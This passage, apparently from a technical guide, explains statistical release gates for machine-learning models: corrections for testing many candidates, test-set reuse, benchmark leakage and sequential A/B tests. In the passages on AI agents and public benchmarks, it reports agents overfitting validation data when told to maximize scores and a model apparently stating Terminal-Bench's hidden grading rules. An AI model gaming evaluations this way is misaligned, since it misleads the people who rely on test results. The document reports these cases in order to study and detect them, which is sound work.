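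The labels can also be wrong. The method treats human judgments as correct, so if the people labeling the answers overlook a kind of harm, the certificate doesn't account for it.

### Searching and testing on the same data

Splitting the data, as Seldonian algorithms do, works poorly when effects are small. A policy may look safe on one half of the data and fail on the other because both estimates are noisy. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, developed an alternative that uses all the data both to choose a policy and to test it. They studied a large technology company's decision about which users should get text-message notifications. The goal was to keep more users, and the guardrail was the cost of the messages.

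The company had 2,949 possible policies and about 13,000 observations from a randomized trial to choose among them. Correcting for all of the policies would make the bounds very wide. SNPL adds random noise to the search, which avoids both splitting the data and making this correction.

1. For each policy, compute the lower bounds for all the constraints and take the worst one.
2. Add random noise to that number and compare it with a noisy version of zero. Keep the policy if its number is higher, and stop once ten policies have passed.
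3. Compute new lower bounds for the policies kept, without the added noise but at a slightly stricter error level.
4. Return the policy with the best estimated goal outcome among those that meet every constraint. If there is none, keep the baseline policy.

The noise limits how much the search can overfit to chance patterns in the sample. With the noise, changing one person's data only slightly changes the probability of keeping any particular set of policies. The choice therefore carries little information about the sample's quirks, and the later bounds need only a small correction. With the settings that Cho and colleagues used, this correction lowers a target error level of 10% to about 8.1% in the third step. The method comes from differential privacy, a field that uses noise to prevent published statistics from revealing individuals' data.

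In return, the final bounds have to cover at most ten policies instead of 2,949. With two constraints per policy and a simple division of the error level, the multiplier on the standard error would be about 2.65 instead of 4.15. By the all-must-pass argument, the error level needs to be divided only among the policies, not among their constraints as well, so SNPL's bounds are somewhat stricter than a release decision requires.

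The researchers measured performance by drawing repeated samples from the trial data and treating estimates from the real data as the true policy values. A policy could not reduce the number of users kept, but it could raise message costs by up to 50%. With 12,000 observations and distribution-free bounds, SNPL found a policy it could certify in 99.3% of runs. The competing methods were several ways of splitting the data and a correction for all the policies, and the best of them found one in 34% of runs. SNPL never returned a policy that broke a constraint. When one of the splitting methods relied on normal approximations with 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the new policies it returned were unsafe.

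The advantage depends on how noisy the data are. In a synthetic test with stronger effects and 2,500 policies, SNPL found an improvement in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the correction over all policies and 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data for the search. The full correction also led to larger average gains than SNPL on the text-message data once there were 4,000 observations and the bounds were normal approximations. SNPL can stop after finding ten acceptable policies, so it may never consider the best one. It seems worth using when there are thousands of policies and the differences between them are small compared with the noise. Otherwise, a simple split is easier to explain and often finds more improvements.

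### Who sets the tolerances

Allowing message costs to rise by 50% is a business decision, and statistical methods cannot determine whether it is right. The Seldonian framework leaves such choices to the user because a doctor, for example, may know which outcomes are unacceptable without knowing how to build a learning algorithm. Spotify's experimentation platform can require every team to include certain company-wide metrics, while each team chooses which metrics it hopes to improve. This division seems sensible, because a team that has already built a candidate has a motive to choose generous tolerances for it.

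Small groups are the most likely to suffer from a generous tolerance. If a language has only 36 test questions, a team can get its candidate through by allowing a large loss in that language or by merging it with a bigger one. Both choices give the weakest protection to the customers the team knows least about. Zhang and colleagues advise basing tolerances on what a loss would mean in the application, not on how uncertain the results are. If the data can't support the tolerance a group needs, the team should collect more data for that group or keep the incumbent there.

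Tolerances that are reasonable individually can together allow a release that makes the chatbot worse for everyone. If the company accepts a loss of 2 points in each of 32 languages, a candidate that is 1 point worse in all of them meets every requirement. The company can prevent this by also requiring a test of overall accuracy, with a tolerance of zero. Because the candidate must pass every test, adding this one requires no change to α, but it can make a good candidate more likely to fail.

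## What changes when many candidates are tried on one test set?

Testing many candidates on one test set raises the chance of a false release, just as counting a gain on any of several metrics as success does. If a team tests 20 candidates that offer no real improvement at α = 5% and ships any that passes, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of a false release, assuming the results are independent. Each test is valid for a single candidate chosen beforehand, but this team chooses candidates after seeing their results.

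Zhang and colleagues simulated such a search. Every candidate had a true loss of 0.0205, just over the tolerance of 0.02, and they tested each one on 2,048 examples at α = 5%. With 100 candidates, the search released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. When they divided α by 100, the rate fell to 3.0%. The uncorrected result implies that each candidate alone had about a 3.6% chance of passing, so each test kept its error rate below the intended 5%. The candidates' results were independent, which makes a harmful release more likely than in most real searches. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so 100 of them have fewer separate chances to pass by luck.

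Selection also exaggerates the winner's score. Suppose a company has 27 new versions of its chatbot, all exactly as good as the incumbent, and measures each one's gain with an independent error of about one point. On average, the top scorer will appear to be 2 points better than the incumbent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, let some companies test variants privately and choose which scores to publish, and that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. The researchers, several of whom worked for a competitor, Cohere, then entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so anyone could gain this much by entering a model twice and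 keeping the better score.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to choose one candidate using development data, then test only that candidate, at the full α, on *certification data*, which the team uses only for the release decision. Thomas and colleagues built this approach into their policy search. It requires a second set of data, and noise in the development data may lead the team to choose the wrong candidate. If that candidate fails, the incumbent stays, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a repaired version needs new certification data.

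*AIRA_2* (2026) describes AI research agents that work partly in this way. One set of labels guides the search, and the system uses another only to choose the final model. A release gate would need a third set, because choosing the best of several finalists inflates the winner's score on the second set.

A team can instead test every candidate on the certification data and divide α among them. With 100 candidates, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, which doubles the normal multiplier from 1.645 to 3.29. Detecting a 2-point gain for the chatbot with 90% power would then take about 5,200 questions, compared with 2,100 for a single candidate. The team can give larger shares of α to the candidates it considers most promising, provided it fixes the shares beforehand and they add up to no more than α.

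Testing in a fixed order avoids dividing α among the candidates. The team ranks the candidates on development data, tests them in that order at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can release any candidate that passed. A false release can happen only if the first bad candidate in the order passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%. But if the first candidate is good and its test has only 64% power, there is a 36% chance that the team never tests the second, however good it is.

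Drawing fresh data for each candidate is the most expensive remedy, and it doesn't fully control false releases. Twenty useless candidates, each tested on a separate test set at α = 5%, still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false release. To limit the chance of any false release across the whole search to 5%, the team also has to divide α among the candidates.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of these corrections. The method is used to choose settings for trained models, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it attaches a label. It tests, for each possible setting, the hypothesis that the error rate is above a chosen limit. It can use any procedure that keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of wrongly accepting even one setting, at or below α. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted setting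 then meets the limit, so the user can choose freely among them, even by looking at the same data again. A release team can likewise ship the best-scoring candidate that passed, although its score will still be exaggerated.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible method, which reassigns a candidate's share of α to others once it passes. For example, a team could start two candidates at 2.5% each. If one passes, the team can test the other at 5%. In their experiments, fixed-order testing was much more powerful than dividing α equally. But they compared neighboring settings of one model, where a sensible order is often obvious, and a team with 20 unrelated ideas has less basis for choosing an order.

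### What developers learn from a verdict

As with InvEvolve's programs, dividing α among the candidates is not enough if later candidates depend on earlier results. Developers usually see that a candidate failed, change something and try again, so the next candidate depends on the test questions through the earlier verdicts.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much test results can reveal about hidden answers. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. A developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on each question. On average, the kept sets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined answers should score about 61% on the test but 50% on new questions. The developer only needs to know whether each submission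 reached 50%. An honest developer who keeps the changes that pass and drops those that fail is doing a milder version of the same thing.

### A gate that counts its uses

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a release gate that accounts for this leakage. Continuous integration means automatically testing every change to software before accepting it. In ease.ml/ci, the user writes a condition on up to three quantities: the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that changed. For example, a condition might require the new accuracy to exceed the old by 2 points, or allow at most 10% of predictions to change. The user also sets a margin of error, a reliability and the number of models to test, and the system calculates how many labeled examples it needs.

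With a margin of one point, the system treats a required gain of 2 points as met if the measured gain is above 3 points, as not met if it is below 1, and as unknown otherwise. The "false-positive-free" mode fails unknown results, which makes the gate a lower-bound rule. The "false-negative-free" mode passes them, like the no-detected-harm rule. Passing unknown results is less dangerous here than usual because the system has fixed the amount of noise in advance. A model that passes is at most two margins short of the requirement, except with the chosen error probability.

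The system counts the models it has tested and raises an alarm when the count reaches the number planned for the test set. The user then supplies a new test set, and the developers can use the old one for development.

The label counts start from Hoeffding's bound. An accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so estimating it to within a margin m takes

N = ln(1/α) / (2m²)

labeled examples. Renggli and colleagues ask for a margin of one point and a reliability of 0.9999, so m is 0.01 and α is 0.0001. For one model, N is 9.21/0.0002, or about 46,000.

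Suppose the team wants to test 32 models. If the verdicts go to someone outside the development team, the developers can't adapt to them, so dividing α by 32 is enough. That takes about 63,000 labels.

If the developers see each verdict, the calculation has to cover every model they might have built in response. There is one possible first model, two possible second models depending on whether the first passed, four possible third models, and so on. Over 32 rounds, that gives 2³² − 1 possible models, or about 4.3 billion. Someone who knew exactly how the developers respond to verdicts could list them all without seeing the test data, so dividing α by 2³² covers whichever models the developers submit. Because N depends on α only through its logarithm, the test set needs about 157,000 labels, two and a half times as many as with hidden verdicts. Using a fresh test set for each of the 32 models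 would take about 2 million labels in total.

The table gives the counts for three conditions, all with the same margin and reliability.

| Condition | One model | 32 models, hidden verdicts | 32 models, visible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accuracy above a limit | 46,100 | 63,400 | 157,000 |
| New accuracy above old | 198,100 | 267,400 | 641,700 |
| New above old, at most 10% of predictions changed | 21,900 | 29,000 | 67,700 |

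The second condition needs four times as many labels as the first because the system estimates each accuracy separately, to within half a percentage point. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 models practical, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Grading a chatbot's answer would take much longer than two seconds.

### Cutting the number of labels

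The last row of the table shows the main saving. If the two models differ on at most 10% of predictions, the paired difference has a small variance. Renggli and colleagues replace Hoeffding's bound with Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance into account, and need about a tenth as many labels. Checking the 10% limit requires no labels, because the system only compares the two models' predictions. If the user sets no limit, the system can estimate the share of changed predictions itself.

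A second way to reduce labeling is to label only the examples on which the models disagree, since the others add nothing to the difference between them, whatever the right answer is. Renggli and colleagues calculate that each new model would then need 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label. But their formula for this figure covers only a single test. Allowing for 32 visible verdicts would raise it to about 6,800 labels.

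The team can also replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developers can have seen only failures on that set, so there is just one possible model in each round, and dividing α by 32 is enough, as with hidden verdicts. But a model that passes early uses up the whole test set. This option suits a strict gate that few candidates pass, and I think it is the most attractive one for teams that release rarely.

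Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight models that a team had entered, one after another, in a 2019 competition to recognize emotions in text messages. The organizers later published 5,509 labeled test messages. Hoeffding's bound would have required 44,268 labels to certify 2-point improvements with a 2-point margin of error and a reliability of 0.998. The 5,509 were enough because successive models differed on no more than 10% of predictions. If the team could see each verdict, the same data supported a margin of 2.2 points.

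The gate kept the seventh model in service and rejected the eighth. The eighth looked better on the developers' own data, but the seventh did better on the published test data. This is a good example of what a gate is for, though one series of eight models can't show how often the gate makes mistakes.

### The Ladder mechanism

Competition leaderboards show entrants their scores, not just whether they passed. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism limits this feedback by showing an entrant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a fixed step. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again. With a step of one percentage point, an entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many times they submit.

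This limits the number of possible histories. With k submissions and n test examples, the error of the leading score is at most roughly proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. The advantage appears only in long competitions. With a one-point step, for roughly the first 2,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's proof allows for more histories than pass-or-fail verdicts would produce.

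Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed scores far above the true 50%, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as the amount by which the best random entry beat 50% by luck. They also replayed 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating competition on the website Kaggle. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, which had not overfitted much. They suggest this is because developers who check only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

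The version in these experiments sets its step automatically and shows a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error. This corresponds to a significance level of about 15%, with no correction for repeated tests. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic. A new best score on this leaderboard is therefore much weaker evidence than passing a gate at α = 5%. The protection also depends on each entrant having only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company would face the same problem if several teams tested their models separately on one test set and shared the results.

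### When AI agents do the searching

AI agents can propose and test hundreds of changes without a break, so they reuse test sets more heavily. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a gate for systems that improve themselves this way. The agent learns only which candidate passed, if any. Like ease.ml/ci, REUSE accounts for every possible history of verdicts, but it gives a larger share of α to each history with few passes. Most changes fail, so the actual history usually has few passes.

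Suppose an agent tests one candidate per round and the overall α is 5%. After 31 failures, the next comparison gets an error budget of 0.0024%. If two of the 31 had passed, there would be 465 possible histories of passes and failures, and the budget would be about eight in a billion. With 10,000 test tasks and models that disagree on 10% of them, the smallest gain REUSE could reliably detect would be about 1.5 points with no passes and 2 points with two.

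Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a small language model that repeatedly adjusted a program for classifying forests. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. Under competing methods, up to 20.7% of promotions brought no true improvement on separate data. REUSE made no such promotions, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing method's.

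Hiding the scores may also do little harm to model performance. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The resulting guarantee is fairly loose, however. With 5,000 test examples and 50 submissions, the first model's score is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh improvement's score is within 4.7. The researchers narrow these intervals by up to half for accurate classifiers, but certifying a one-point gain would still take much more data.

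Bertran and colleagues also suggest why reuse often does less damage than the theory allows. Fresh agents could largely reproduce the best models from descriptions of 32 tokens (short pieces of text), without access to the validation data used in the search. A description that short can name a type of model and a few training settings, but it can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

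The result was different when agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These extra gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short descriptions. A release team could check a suspicious candidate the same way, by having someone rebuild it from a brief summary.

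### Public benchmarks

Counting histories accounts only for what developers learn from verdicts. It offers no protection if a model has trained on the test questions, which is a serious risk with public benchmarks.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by turning existing math problems into templates and generating new versions with different numbers and wording. It tested 16 language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On AIME 2024, a well-known competition, average accuracy fell from 84.5% on the original problems to 70.3% on the new versions, and every model did worse. On AIME 2025, which had circulated for less time, average accuracy fell by 7.1 points. It changed by about a point or less on GSM8K, a set of easy problems, and on Beyond-AIME, a hard set that fewer people use. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the AIME drops, which probably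 come from the models' familiarity with the original problems.

Leaks can be much worse in individual models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models (language models not yet trained to act as assistants). Given a few sample questions, some wrote out other test questions with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems and their reference solutions. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but the search counted only near-exact copies, so it could have missed other leaks.

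When two versions of a model are compared, a leak that helps both equally does little harm, but the newer version may have seen more of the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents using grading rules hidden from them. Kimi-K3.1-Pro appeared to state hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, appeared to do so on one. A gate that compared the two models on this benchmark could count knowledge of the rules as improvement. Adding more tasks from the same benchmark would increase confidence in that result without correcting it.

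The best protection is a private test set, or new questions written after training. New questions have become cheaper in some fields. Cheng and colleagues converted all 1,319 GSM8K problems into templates for about $100, and each further version costs almost nothing. Templates work only where a program can compute the answer, and several versions of one problem provide less information than the same number of separate problems.

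## Can a team stop a live test once the result looks clear?

A private test set reflects the team's guess at what customers will ask, and it can't show how customers will react to the answers. Many companies therefore finish with a live test. In an *A/B test*, they randomly assign users to the candidate or the incumbent and compare the results. These arrive day by day, and a team that sees a clear lead will want to stop and ship. With an ordinary confidence bound, stopping whenever the lead looks clear raises the false-release rate well above α. Other statistical tests allow early stopping, but they usually need more data to have the same chance of passing a good candidate.

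### From a few users to everyone

Each month, GitHub trains dozens of candidates for the Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Each candidate first goes through offline tests, and then engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use it in their daily work. The most promising ones handle a small percentage of real requests in an A/B test. In the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and kept the May model because none was good enough to replace it. The model that passed in November had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, and users hid its suggestions 25.6% less often.

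That model also showed 24.5% fewer suggestions. If GitHub counts acceptances per suggestion shown, users accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total (0.755 × 1.265 = 0.955). Some developers had complained about too many suggestions, so this may be a good trade, but a gate that required more accepted suggestions would have rejected the model. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, which discusses its code-completion model, warns that focusing heavily on acceptance rates can favor short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the suggested characters that users keep, and ships only when statistically significant improvements hold up in real use.

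After a small test, companies usually release the candidate to more users in stages. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft ran a new A/B test in each group of users, or ring, before moving to the next.

| Ring | Users | Time | Requirement to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | Feature works; no serious fault that moves a guardrail by over about 10% |
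| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | As above, and no harm to product use |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Gain on metrics close to the change; no harm elsewhere |
| All users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Gain on overall metrics or those close to the change |

The requirements get stricter because teams can detect smaller effects in larger rings. In the first ring, a team could detect changes of about 10% in a crash metric within a week. With outside volunteers, it could detect changes of about 3% in guardrails and 1% in the main success metrics, and in the last ring the detectable change was usually 0.5% or less.

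Randomization also helped teams find problems that users didn't report. When the Word team made a "mobile view" the default on Android, most of the volunteers who sent feedback liked it. But engagement rose among the roughly 30% of users who created or edited documents and fell among those who only read them. The team redesigned the feature.

Some companies automate the stages. *SQR* (2018) describes a LinkedIn system that recommends the next increase by balancing speed, the quality of the evidence and the risk to users. At Uber, a statistical test on each metric can trigger a *rollback*, which returns users to the incumbent.

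A live test usually needs much more data than an offline one because each customer sees only one version, so the results can't be paired. To detect an improvement from 80% to 82% of customers helped, with 90% power at α = 5%, the chatbot company would need about 6,600 customers in each group, compared with 2,100 questions in the paired offline test.

### What repeated looks do to the error level

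Suppose the company looks at the results five times, after every 1,320 customers in each group, and ships as soon as the ordinary lower bound is above zero. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the chance of a false release is about 13% instead of 5%. The estimate drifts up and down as data come in, and each look is another chance to see it at a high point. The 13% is lower than the 23% for five independent metrics because each look includes all the earlier data.

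Checking the results more often raises the error rate further. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) reports that the rate can more than double in a test with 10,000 samples, a common size online. With no limit on the number of looks or the length of the test, a useless candidate would almost certainly pass the ordinary bound eventually.

Bayesian statistics often do not solve this problem, although some vendors present them as a solution, as Spotify explained in a September 2026 article. Most platforms that offer Bayesian tests start by default from a "flat prior", which treats all possible gains as equally plausible, and stop when the probability that the candidate is better passes a threshold. In the standard normal model, a 95% threshold is the same rule as a one-sided test at 5%, so five looks would again produce a 13% error rate. Other Bayesian stopping rules do control the error, including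 one closely related to the betting test described below.

### Planning the looks

A *group-sequential test* shares α among a planned series of looks. With five looks and a total α of 5%, the simplest version tests at 1% each time, which requires the estimate to be 2.33 standard errors above zero. This is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. Pocock's design allows for that overlap and requires 2.12 standard errors at every look, which keeps the total error at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming design is very strict at first and leaves most of α for the end.

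The table shows the estimated gain, in percentage points, that the chatbot would need at each look.

| Customers per group | Ordinary bound | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,320 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 2,640 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 3,960 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 5,280 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 6,600 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With the same maximum number of customers, the power to detect a 2-point gain falls from 90% to about 84% with Pocock's design and about 89% with O'Brien–Fleming. O'Brien–Fleming seems the better choice for a release gate because it reduces power only slightly and allows a very early release only if the gain is very large.

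Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* (2023) explains that teams can fix how much of α they may have used by each point in the test, rather than the exact times of the looks. Under a quadratic rule at α = 5%, they may use 0.2% by the time a fifth of the data is in and 1.25% by halfway. If they skip a look, they can use its share of α later. They need to know the final sample size in advance. In Spotify's simulations, the error rate rose to 7% or 8% when twice the planned number of users arrived.

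*Let Them Peek* (2026) explains why large platforms rarely use these tests. Teams dislike a stopping rule that changes the standard they must meet at the end, and the usual formulas assume each day's data are independent of the previous day's, but platform metrics are strongly correlated from day to day. The paper also proposes a correction for the exaggerated gains measured in tests that stop early. In the chatbot example, a candidate with a true gain of 2 points can pass Pocock's first look only if its measured gain is at least 3.2 points. Releasing it may be correct, but the measured gain would overstate the true improvement by at least 1.2 points.

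### A test that can stop at any time

An *anytime-valid* test lets a team check the results after each observation and stop at any time. Suppose the chatbot company generates both models' answers to each live question, shows the customer one of them and has people grade both. This keeps the comparison paired, though it can't measure how customers react. Let X be +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The company chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, starts with a product of 1, and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each question. It releases the candidate if the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 at α = 5%.

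The guarantee comes from an argument about a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fraction λ of her money on the candidate before each question. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies her money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is no more likely than a loss, so each bet is fair or unfavorable to her. Her average wealth when she leaves is therefore at most $1, whatever rule she uses to decide when to leave.

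Now suppose she leaves as soon as she has $20. Her money can never fall below zero. If she had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20, her average wealth on leaving would be more than 0.05 × $20, or $1, which is impossible. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company looks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

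The argument also works for graded scores, as long as X stays between −1 and 1. The company must choose each λ before seeing the result it applies to. If the candidate is no better, the expected value of X given the earlier results must be zero or less at every step. To allow a tolerance of ε, the company can bet on X + ε instead of X, with λ small enough that no factor can be negative.

After 60 wins and 40 losses, the product is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, which is below the 20 needed to pass. The same results pass the exact test if the company fixes the sample size beforehand. After 120 wins and 80 losses, the product is about 56, which is enough to pass. If wins and losses arrived at exactly this rate, the product would reach 20 after 90 wins and 60 losses, while the exact test would need only 48 wins and 32 losses.

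*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) notes that dividing 1 by the product gives a p-value, which makes the two tests easier to compare. After 60 wins and 40 losses, this p-value is 0.13, while the exact test gives 0.028.

Suppose a company is planning a test in which exactly one model is right on 10% of the questions, and the candidate truly wins 60% of those. A fixed test needs about 2,100 questions for 90% power. The betting test needs a maximum of about 3,000 for the same power, but it can stop early. If it runs until the candidate passes, it uses about 1,500 on average. The betting test therefore compares worst with the fixed test when the early results are unlucky or the company can't extend the test.

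The choice of λ also affects power. With λ = 0.2, the product measures how many times more likely the results are if the candidate wins 60% of the decisive questions than if it wins half, so 0.2 is the best choice at a 60% win rate. A much larger λ can push the product below 1 even for a good candidate. With λ = 0.5, the product after 60 wins and 40 losses is only 0.03.

A team that doesn't know the likely win rate can spread its money over several bets. Wu and colleagues average four products, with λ at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, to test changes that a system proposes to itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses related gates for AI agents. On the chatbot's results, the four-bet average would be 2.8 after 100 decisive questions and 15.8 after 200, still short of 20. The betting argument would no longer hold if the company looked at the results and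 then used only the largest of the four products.

The same idea can produce a confidence interval that is valid at every moment. *AdapBench* (2026), a system for detecting changes in software speed, bets against many possible values of the average at once. The interval consists of the values it has not yet ruled out. It reports a change if the whole interval lies outside a 3% band. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes Adobe's use of a simpler version based on a normal approximation.

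### Choosing between the two

Spotify compared the methods in simulations with 500 users per group, a true gain of 0.2 standard deviations and one-sided tests at α = 5%. An ordinary test run once, at the end, would have about 94% power.

| Test | Power, 14 looks | 56 looks | A look after every pair of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, correct planned size | 90% | 89% | not run |
| Group-sequential, planned for 750 per group | 83% | 82% | not run |
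| Anytime-valid (likelihood-ratio version) | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Ordinary test, α divided by number of looks | 75% | 62% | 40% |

The group-sequential rows use the quadratic rule. The anytime-valid test has lower power partly because it also guards against errors at looks after the 500th pair, and this experiment has no such looks. With only 14 looks, even dividing α equally among them did slightly better.

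*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) argues that a test with a planned end can avoid this loss. At each moment, the team calculates the probability that the candidate would pass the planned final test if the two models were equally good. Suppose the chatbot's final test requires 59 wins in 100 decisive questions, and the candidate has 55 wins after 80. If the models were equally good, the candidate would have a 99.9% chance of winning at least four of the remaining 20. The company could stop then and use a random draw to release the candidate with that probability, without raising the overall error level. To avoid the random draw, it would have to wait for the 59th win. The method preserves the power of the final test, but a release that doesn't depend on a random draw is often possible only near the end.

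A group-sequential test is usually the better choice if a company knows roughly how many users the test will reach. Spotify's *Experimentation RFP* says that this method needs at most a few percent more users, while anytime-valid methods can need 50% more. Anytime-valid tests are useful if traffic is unpredictable or a team needs to react to every new result. Spotify's platform uses a group-sequential test if the team enters an expected sample size and an anytime-valid one otherwise.

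### Proof of gain and proof of harm

A company can also use a live test to monitor a rollout, continuing unless the data show harm. This applies the no-detected-harm rule over time, and it has the same weakness when there are few users.

Suppose the first stage of the chatbot's rollout has 500 customers per group, and the candidate is truly 3 points worse. A monitor that halts the rollout if the upper confidence bound on the gain is below zero would stop it only about 31% of the time. With 10,000 customers per group, the monitor would stop it almost every time. At 500 per group, a gate that required proof of gain would almost never pass this candidate, but it would also hold back 80% of candidates that are 2 points better.

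In a monitor, α limits the rate of false alarms, where the monitor halts a good candidate. It doesn't limit the rate of false releases. Looking repeatedly without a correction therefore makes the monitor stop too often, but no less likely to catch harm. Correcting for false alarms does make the monitor less likely to catch harm, as in the simulations with 32 slices.

Companies with many metrics still need such a correction, or staff will start to ignore the alarms. Microsoft's experimentation platform sends an alert when a metric moves significantly beyond a preset range, such as a 5% drop in the click rate on Bing pages. The platform corrects for the number of tests, ranks alerts by severity and shuts down some experiments automatically. It also checks whether the two groups have the expected relative sizes. In 2020, this check revealed that an experiment was reading old, corrupt device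 IDs for the new version's group, which had made that group too large.

A program with a memory leak may run for minutes or hours before it crashes. In *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, Lindon and Kallus (2026) analyzed a live test that randomly assigned devices to an existing software version or a new one. They estimated how many devices would have crashed so far if all of them had run each version. Their anytime-valid test detected more crashes in the new version almost immediately. Monitoring works well for this kind of fault because crashes are easy to count and engineers can quickly restore the old version.

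A monitor alone is defensible for an early stage if few users are exposed, harm would appear quickly and the company can undo the harm. In the first stage of the chatbot's rollout, a 3-point loss would mean about 15 more customers without a correct answer. This reasoning would not justify relying on a monitor alone to test an insulin policy, because a rollback can't undo an overdose. A release to everyone still requires a lower-bound test, even if the monitor raised no alarm in a small group.

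The company can require positive evidence in the first stage too, if it sets a looser tolerance there. With 500 customers per group and a tolerance of 10 points, a candidate that is 10 or more points worse has at most a 5% chance of passing, and one that is 2 points better passes almost every time. The company can then tighten the tolerance in later stages as more users arrive. It can test at the full α in each stage, because a candidate has to pass every stage to reach all users.

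*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) examines launches after tests that show neither clear gain nor clear harm. It proposes blocking a launch if the expected loss on a guardrail exceeds a limit set by a central board. Noisier data raise the expected loss, so an underpowered test is no longer an easy way to pass. For example, if the estimated gain is zero and all true gains were equally plausible beforehand, the expected loss is 0.4 points with a standard error of one point and 0.8 points with a standard error of two.

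A low expected loss does not prove that a candidate is an improvement. Spotify points out that a team that starts from a flat prior and ships once the expected loss is small enough will release a useless candidate about half the time. That is acceptable only if shipping and maintaining a useless change has no downside.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a less strict approach for recommendation systems. Severe harm on a guardrail blocks a change, while moderate harm sends it to human reviewers, who can approve it if the benefit is large enough. This avoids discarding a valuable change over a small loss. But because reviewers can approve a change that failed the test, the test's original error level no longer applies to the final decision.

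### When early results mislead

Anytime-valid tests correct for repeated looks at the data but not for effects that change over time. One such effect is the *novelty effect*, in which users try a feature because it is new and then lose interest. Suppose the candidate chatbot raises the share of customers helped by 3 percentage points in its first week but lowers it by 1 point in every later week. A large enough sequential test would pass the candidate within days. That result would be correct for the first week, but the release would make the chatbot worse in the weeks that follow.

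Delayed outcomes can cause a similar reversal. Lindon and Kallus simulated 500 users for whom a new version usually brought purchases much sooner but made them smaller and less frequent. The new version led at first, but its eventual value per user was less than half the old version's. They say that when conditions change over time, their method is meant to describe what has happened so far, not to stop early and declare a winner. In many cases, the team should keep watching until every user has been in the test for a set period.

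A sensible rule is to stop a test at any time for harm, but to release for gain only after a minimum period, such as two full weeks. Xia and colleagues found that most tests with outside volunteers needed two weeks anyway, partly because a metric such as weekly retention can't be measured until users have had time to return. A team can also plot the gain by the number of days since each user first saw the candidate. If the gain is shrinking, the average over the whole test overstates the lasting gain. After release, the team can keep a small random group of users on the incumbent to check whether the gain lasts.

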